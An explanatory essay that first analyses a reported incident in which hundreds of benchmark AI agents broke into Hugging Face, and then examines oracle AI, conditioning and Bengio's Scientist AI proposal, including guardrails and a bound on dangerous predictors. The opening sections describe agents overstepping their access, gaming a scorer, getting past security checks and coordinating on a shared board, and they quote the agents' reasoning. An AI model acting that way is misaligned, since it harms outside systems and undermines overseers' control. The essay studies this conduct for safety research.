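In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, gives her personal view that the incident goes more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. A commenter on her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating or hiding information became useful for doing so.

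That explanation is consistent with instrumental convergence. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that access and resources would help with almost any task, so an AI wouldn't need malice or a love of power to seek them. Many of the agents seem to have reasoned that access and resources would help them. Agents working on different programs all sought credentials and control of other computers, although no task called for breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued capabilities that might be useful to the whole group.

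The incident is weaker evidence that different final goals lead to the same means, because the 700 agents were not independent cases. They had different programs to attack, but all were trying to pass the same benchmark. Most were also copies of one model. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The agents also read each other's messages. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

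Training may also have given the agents a habit of seeking access. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of tools, which became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. A model with this habit would probe its surroundings even when doing so served no purpose. METR found that agents often had no clear account of how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and joined the attack in the broad hope of finding something interesting. They were less calculating than the agent in the theorem, which compares every end state before choosing a door.

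The agents fit the popular picture of the thesis least well on self-preservation. Several ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to give the others information about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score might do this if it had nothing left to lose, but it would gain nothing from it. The behaviour makes more sense if the agent also valued the group's success. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing its own task, and ending its run would raise the chances of 100 others by 5 percentage points each. Stopping would give up 0.01 expected passes and add 5. One agent with plenty of its budget left reasoned this way before it agreed to stop: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

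The sacrifices are consistent with the thesis, because survival is only a means, and an agent should give it up when doing so serves the goal better. But they show that individual agents' tendency towards self-preservation is a poor guide to the danger from a group. Switching off one agent achieves little if its discoveries are already on the message board and hundreds of others can continue the work.

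METR also found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely about avoiding detection by the people who could have stopped them. An agent planning to keep its access over the long term should have treated human attention as a major threat. The investigators can't rule out that they missed more serious cases of concealment. On the available evidence, the agents were trying to get a passing score and took whatever access seemed likely to help, with no sign of a longer plan to hold on to power. Cotra's comparison with a takeover depends on future agents becoming more ambitious and more secretive.

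The incident provides some of the evidence Thorstad had asked for that capable agents would lack moral motivation. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, so they were not the moral fools Thorstad objects to. But very few stopped. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Moral considerations did affect some agents. A few refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a dataset because it would have meant manipulating a real person.

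Circumstances made a large difference too. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The tests also lacked safeguards that OpenAI uses for its public products. When the company later ran the benchmark with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

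This supports Thorstad's suggestion that some threats have straightforward fixes, but a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company launches tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI had. If 10% of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 2,000 to 20. If those 20 can communicate, one that finds a way in can share it with the rest.

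The agents' mistake about the scorer suggests a way to test how much their behaviour depended on the score. Researchers could give new agents the same impossible tasks in a secure simulation and tell half of them, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. An agent that wanted only to pass would submit the flag and stop. If agents kept collecting credentials once they could pass, the score would not explain it, and researchers would have to consider a trained habit, loyalty to the group or a more general desire for access.

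## Scientist AI and the case for passive prediction

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a benchmark. A system that wasn't trying to achieve anything would have had no reason to break in. That is the appeal of passive prediction, in which an AI answers questions about the world without choosing its answers for their effects.

### Oracles and tools

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. An oracle with no access to robots or bank accounts can still influence the people who read its answers, and if it had goals, it could try to achieve them through those people. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

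The oracle's safety depends heavily on how developers train it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers had assumed they would have to reward it for accurate predictions. An oracle that maximized its long-run accuracy could lie now to get more computing power later. It could also try to make the world easier to predict, for example by eliminating people.

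Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in the same year. His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen later replied that companies would face constant pressure to turn tools into agents, because software that acts by itself is faster than software that has to wait for a person to approve each step. Gwern also argued that a system learns better if it can choose its own experiments and data.

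Language models have followed the path Gwern described. In 2020 GPT-3 only continued text, and six years later OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once. This shows that a safe tool may not remain one, though it doesn't show that tools are unsafe.

### Predicting text from the wrong author

A user can treat a text predictor as an oracle by giving it the beginning of a document that would be valuable if it existed. Hubinger and colleagues call this conditioning. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is probably what a real document with that title would say. When they presented the title as that of a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model began to set out a solution. In both cases it may have been predicting what such a document would contain rather than making its best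 attempt at the problem.

The main danger is that the most likely author of the predicted text may be another AI. Suppose a user asks for a breakthrough that people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making this year. The model also assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability that someone has secretly built an AI capable of it, and a 50% chance that such an AI would publish the result. The probability that an AI wrote a document reporting the breakthrough is then 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0001), or about 83%. If that AI is hostile, an accurate prediction will reproduce whatever the AI would have written to mislead its readers. This can happen even if the predictor has no goals of its own.

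Asking for a document from 2050 raises the same problem, because powerful AIs may be writing much of the text by then. Hubinger and colleagues prefer to have the model predict people doing difficult work in a world without such AIs. They also suggest labelling training text with its date and web address, so users can specify a trusted source. But the more impressive the requested work, the lower the probability the model assigns to a human having written it. Even so, in 2023 they considered conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from a language model.

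### Recording who said what

Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a statement is true, rather than predict the next words of a document. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) compares it to a scientist who tries to understand the world, as opposed to an agent that tries to change it. LawZero is a nonprofit whose research Bengio directs.

Bengio and colleagues would first have software turn most sentences in the training data into records of who said what, where and when. For example, one record would state that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven statements would enter the data as facts, in a visibly different form.

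The system then learns to explain these records. For each claim someone makes, one possible explanation must be that the claim is true. A component called the explainer generates others, such as the writer's motives or culture, and the predictor assigns each a probability. Users can later use the form reserved for facts to ask whether the claim is true, rather than what a person would say.

Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a hypothesis deserves once the data have been taken into account:

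P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

P(hypothesis) is the prior, the probability before seeing the data. The proposed prior gives more weight to explanations with short descriptions.

An invented example shows how this could reduce prejudice. Ten writers publish articles claiming that men from a certain group are unusually violent. The predictor starts with a 20% probability that the claim is true, or odds of 0.25, and each writer is twice as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. If all ten investigated independently, the odds rise to 0.25 × 2¹⁰ = 256, a probability of 99.6%. If nine of them copied the first, the odds rise only to 0.5, a probability of 33%. In both cases, a text predictor is trained on the same ten articles and learns to repeat the claim.

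Bengio told 80,000 Hours that current language models share the biases of the population, and that Scientist AI would not absorb them as easily because its explanations must fit everything else it has learned. For a stereotype repeated across many articles, his argument works only if the system can tell that the articles aren't independent evidence. Ten writers who grew up with the same stereotype may never have read each other's work, in which case the records would contain no evidence of copying.

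### Training that ignores the effects of answers

Consequence-invariant training never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out thumbs-up ratings, and it also rules out choosing between saved versions of a predictor by how well their answers turned out after release. OpenAI made this kind of choice when it released the GPT-4o update partly because trial users liked it.

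The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers would train it on questions such as "If the system released a survival forecast of 10%, how many patients would survive?" The predictor would then contain a detailed model of those effects, but it would not use that model to choose its answers.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, based on symmetry. In one example, a counter moves up or down by one at each step. If the system publishes a probability of "up" between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the true probability, so any forecast in this range is correct. A system with the goal of getting the counter to +10 could keep forecasting 3/4 until the counter got there, and every forecast would be accurate.

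A consequence-invariant predictor can't consistently push the counter towards +10. Swapping up and down leaves the problem unchanged, so the forecast for "up" at −3 must equal the forecast for "down" at +3. If the predictor pushes the counter up from −3, it must also push it down from +3, away from +10. At zero, it must forecast exactly 1/2 for each direction.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has gaps. A predictor could still steer the counter towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, and they have not analysed this. They require symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors. They also accept that this symmetry is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

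Developers may later train a new predictor on data that includes the results of people acting on an earlier predictor's answers. The call centre's accidental feedback loop, in which a model became more biased after being retrained on its own dispatch records, could therefore still occur. But if the records also included the earlier predictor's advice, the new predictor could account for the influence of that advice.

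### A guardrail on each answer

A predictor with no interest in consequences would answer a question about building a bomb as readily as any other. The scaffold would therefore ask it a second question before releasing an answer, about how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail compares the two:

increase in risk = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

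If the increase reaches a threshold, the system gives no answer. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, the increase is 1.10, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

Small risks can still add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, and the system releases a thousand answers that each fall just below it. If the increases add together, they total almost 10. That multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume that the total is acceptable for each use.

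The guardrail selects outputs based on their expected effects, so the complete system has a limited form of agency, like the kitchen robot that checked its plans for hazards. But people write the guardrail's criterion and can inspect it, unlike a hidden goal.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if the predictor underestimates harm in the right places. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering at all. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

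P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The training loss measures how far a predictor is from the Bayesian posterior overall. A loss band is a group of predictors with nearly the same loss. Among all the networks that random initialisation could produce before training, some fraction in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction in any band.

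The proof is that, after training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher.

Suppose R_shell is one in a billion. If training makes dangerous predictors up to a thousand times more common within a band, the probability of getting one is at most one in a million. If it makes them up to a hundred million times more common, the limit is one in ten. At a billion times, the limit reaches 100% and the theorem gives no assurance. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on R_shell and this multiplier, and nobody can compute either in practice.

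The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 100 wrong safety judgements per user to severely harm 100 healthy users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any particular error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

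But the tiny number depends on the errors being independent, which is a poor assumption for a systematic bias. Suppose that 1% of predictors have the same blind spot and treat agreeing with a user as harmless. Each of them could make all 10,000 errors without any plan, because the errors have the same cause, and the dangerous fraction would then be 1%.

A more general, geometric version of their argument represents a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with very many dimensions, only a small fraction of which matter for the harm. If 10,000 out of a million dimensions matter and the direction is random, those 10,000 contain 1% of the squared error on average, and the probability that they contain at least 2% is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. The calculation again assumes that errors favour no particular direction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the result can fail if harmful errors lie in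 directions where predictors with the same loss commonly differ.

Sampling random networks wouldn't settle the matter, because almost none of them predict well. The low-loss bands are the important ones, because a finished predictor would be there. Nobody knows what fraction of the random networks in those bands would be dangerous.

C_bad raises a different problem, because rarity alone does not protect against dangerous predictors. Networks that write grammatical English are also extremely rare among random ones, yet training reliably finds them because better grammar lowers the loss. The argument for a small C_bad is that being dangerous does not lower the loss in this way. Predictors in the same band have nearly the same loss, and consequence-invariant training never rewards harmful results, so it could favour dangerous predictors only through some feature that happens to be associated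 with danger.

That is a good reason to expect C_bad to be far smaller than it would be if training rewarded results in the world, but it doesn't show that C_bad is small enough. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses, and testing whether features that influence training, such as the size of the parameter updates, also predict which ones are dangerous. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

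A weaker result doesn't assume that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, and it will then be safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. This result doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that developers would have in practice.

### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Even if training never rewards a goal, it might produce an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal. Such a process could answer nearly every question honestly and underestimate harm only when that served its goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that a harmful pattern of errors has to be coordinated, whatever its cause, and that coordinated patterns are rare within a given range of loss. Developers must also give questions about harm a significant share of the training, so that errors on them raise the loss.

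An inner optimiser could coordinate its errors more easily than the reply implies, since one mechanism would generate them all. The risk depends on how rare such mechanisms are, and counting the errors they would produce doesn't measure that. The loss is also an average, so it would hardly change if the network gave a deliberately false answer to one harm question in a million.

Two features of the design do make such a scheme harder. The predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, although a scaffold could give it a history of earlier questions. And when it reasons through the explainer, its conclusion must follow from written statements that people can inspect. Hubinger and colleagues also believe that hidden goals are less of a problem for predictors in general than for any other approach they know, because prediction is a simple objective. They hope that tools for examining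 a network's internals can deal with the remaining risk.

A related objection is that a model's answers may differ from the information it represents internally. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the standard example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, a system trained to predict the camera's images will predict a diamond. The system may represent the theft internally, but its training doesn't reward reporting the theft.

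Scientist AI is meant to reduce this problem by separating claims from facts. An ordinary language model can tell a user what someone would say about the diamond, whereas Scientist AI could give the probability that it is still in the vault. The system has to use mathematics, computer programs and measurements to learn what it means for a statement to be expressed as fact, and then apply this to subjects such as psychology, where nearly all the data are claims. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if this failed, the system would be uncertain, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1.

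It could also be confidently wrong if the factual form came to mean "what a careful expert would accept", which agrees with the truth wherever experts can check. Bengio and colleagues expect training to penalise such a meaning, because a more complicated interpretation should explain the data less compactly. They acknowledge that this is an assumption to test, and that a network could still have knowledge it can't express in words.

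### When the predictor becomes part of an agent

When forecasts are self-fulfilling, more than one can be accurate, so someone has to choose which to give. In the earlier survival example, a forecast of either 10% or 50% would come true if given. The predictor would report what follows from each, and the scaffold would choose between them by a published rule, such as preferring the one that leads to fewer deaths. This works well for patients, but less well for Bengio's example of an election in which voters will support whichever candidate the AI predicts will win. Any rule for choosing a forecast would then also choose the winner, so the safest course would be to give no forecast.

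Gwern's objection that agents learn better also applies here. Scientist AI can't run experiments, and records alone often can't show what causes what. In the radiotherapy example, no predictor could have learned from the hospital's recent records that treatment worked. Bengio answers that the system can learn from other people's experiments and calculate which new experiment would be most informative. People, or a scaffold under a guardrail, could then run it.

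Bengio also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models because it reasons in a more structured way. Wiblin, who interviewed him, doubted this because AI companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies were too busy competing with each other to try a different approach. The mathematics is now public, but only experiments can show whether the system is as capable as he expects.

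Software could turn Scientist AI, like any predictor, into an agent by carrying out whichever action the predictor rates most likely to achieve a user's goal. The arguments about power-seeking could then apply to the combined system.

Searching for the best action also tends to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail approves one harmful action in 10,000. If software tries 100,000 harmful variations, about ten will get through. Bengio hopes to prevent this by training the agent and the guardrail together in the same network, and by rejecting actions whenever the guardrail's estimate is uncertain. He says that similar mathematics can provide guarantees for such an agent, but the 2026 paper doesn't cover agents, and LawZero describes them as current research.

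### What exists so far

The July 2026 paper contains definitions, proofs and informal arguments, but no experiments. It specifies what the software that converts text into records must do, but doesn't provide a finished method. In April 2026 Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. LawZero also planned to fine-tune larger existing models and measure whether they became less deceptive without becoming less capable.

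LawZero had already found that even a little fine-tuning lowered most open models' benchmark scores, probably because their developers had trained them too closely on the benchmarks. A drop in scores would therefore not show that the new method had made a model less capable.

The mathematical guarantee applies only to models trained from scratch, so it would not cover a fine-tuned model. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments, but a full-scale model would cost billions. Wiblin reports that critics worry Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter because other systems are advancing so quickly.

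Bengio proposes starting with a guardrail for existing agents, which would need less computing power than a general system because it would specialise in predicting harm. This could be useful even without a guarantee, since a monitor trained differently from the agent would be less likely to share its goals. But Bengio also warns that an agent can find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself, so a guardrail that uses little computing power may work best on the least dangerous systems.

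### Ordinary bias under an honest predictor

The theorem addresses the danger that the predictor itself will develop goals nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, and the safety of agents built on the predictor. Many of the harms from ordinary bias belong to these excluded categories. In the hotline experiment, GPT-2's biased advice influenced people even though the model had no agency, so a guarantee against hidden goals would not have prevented that influence.

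Separating claims from facts could still help. If a model recommends a police response because people often write that a certain group is violent, a system that estimates whether that claim is true might do better. Researchers could test this by giving Scientist AI the paired transcripts from the dispatch audit, with and without a cue about the person's identity.

Missing data would remain a problem. Suppose police visits injure 2 in 100 men in a mental health crisis, but few of these injuries are recorded, so the Bayesian posterior puts the risk at 1 in 1,000. A predictor that matches the posterior exactly will underestimate the risk by a factor of 20. The predictor would still count as safe under the theorem, because the theorem measures harm using the same posterior.

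An accurate predictor can still have biases that are morally objectionable. If group membership improves a prediction, the posterior will depend on it, and so will the output of an honest predictor unless its designers add a rule against using it.

The guardrail could enforce such a rule, but only if the designers include unequal treatment in their definition of harm. It would also need to compare multiple answers. In the police example, the advice to send police may be equally risky for every caller. The bias lies in giving that advice more often to callers who mention the group, which nobody can see in a single call.

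The guardrail withholds answers as a precaution, but withholding an answer may also be risky, and Bengio and colleagues say that such situations need separate analysis. An emergency line is one example, because a caller who gets no answer may wait longer for help. If the predictor is less certain about people who rarely appear in its data, the guardrail may withhold answers about them more often.

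When the system does answer, it gives a probability, such as a 12% chance that the man will become violent. If a call centre sends police whenever the figure passes 10%, the probability becomes an instruction, like a flag in the hotline experiment. The call centre itself would choose the 10% threshold.
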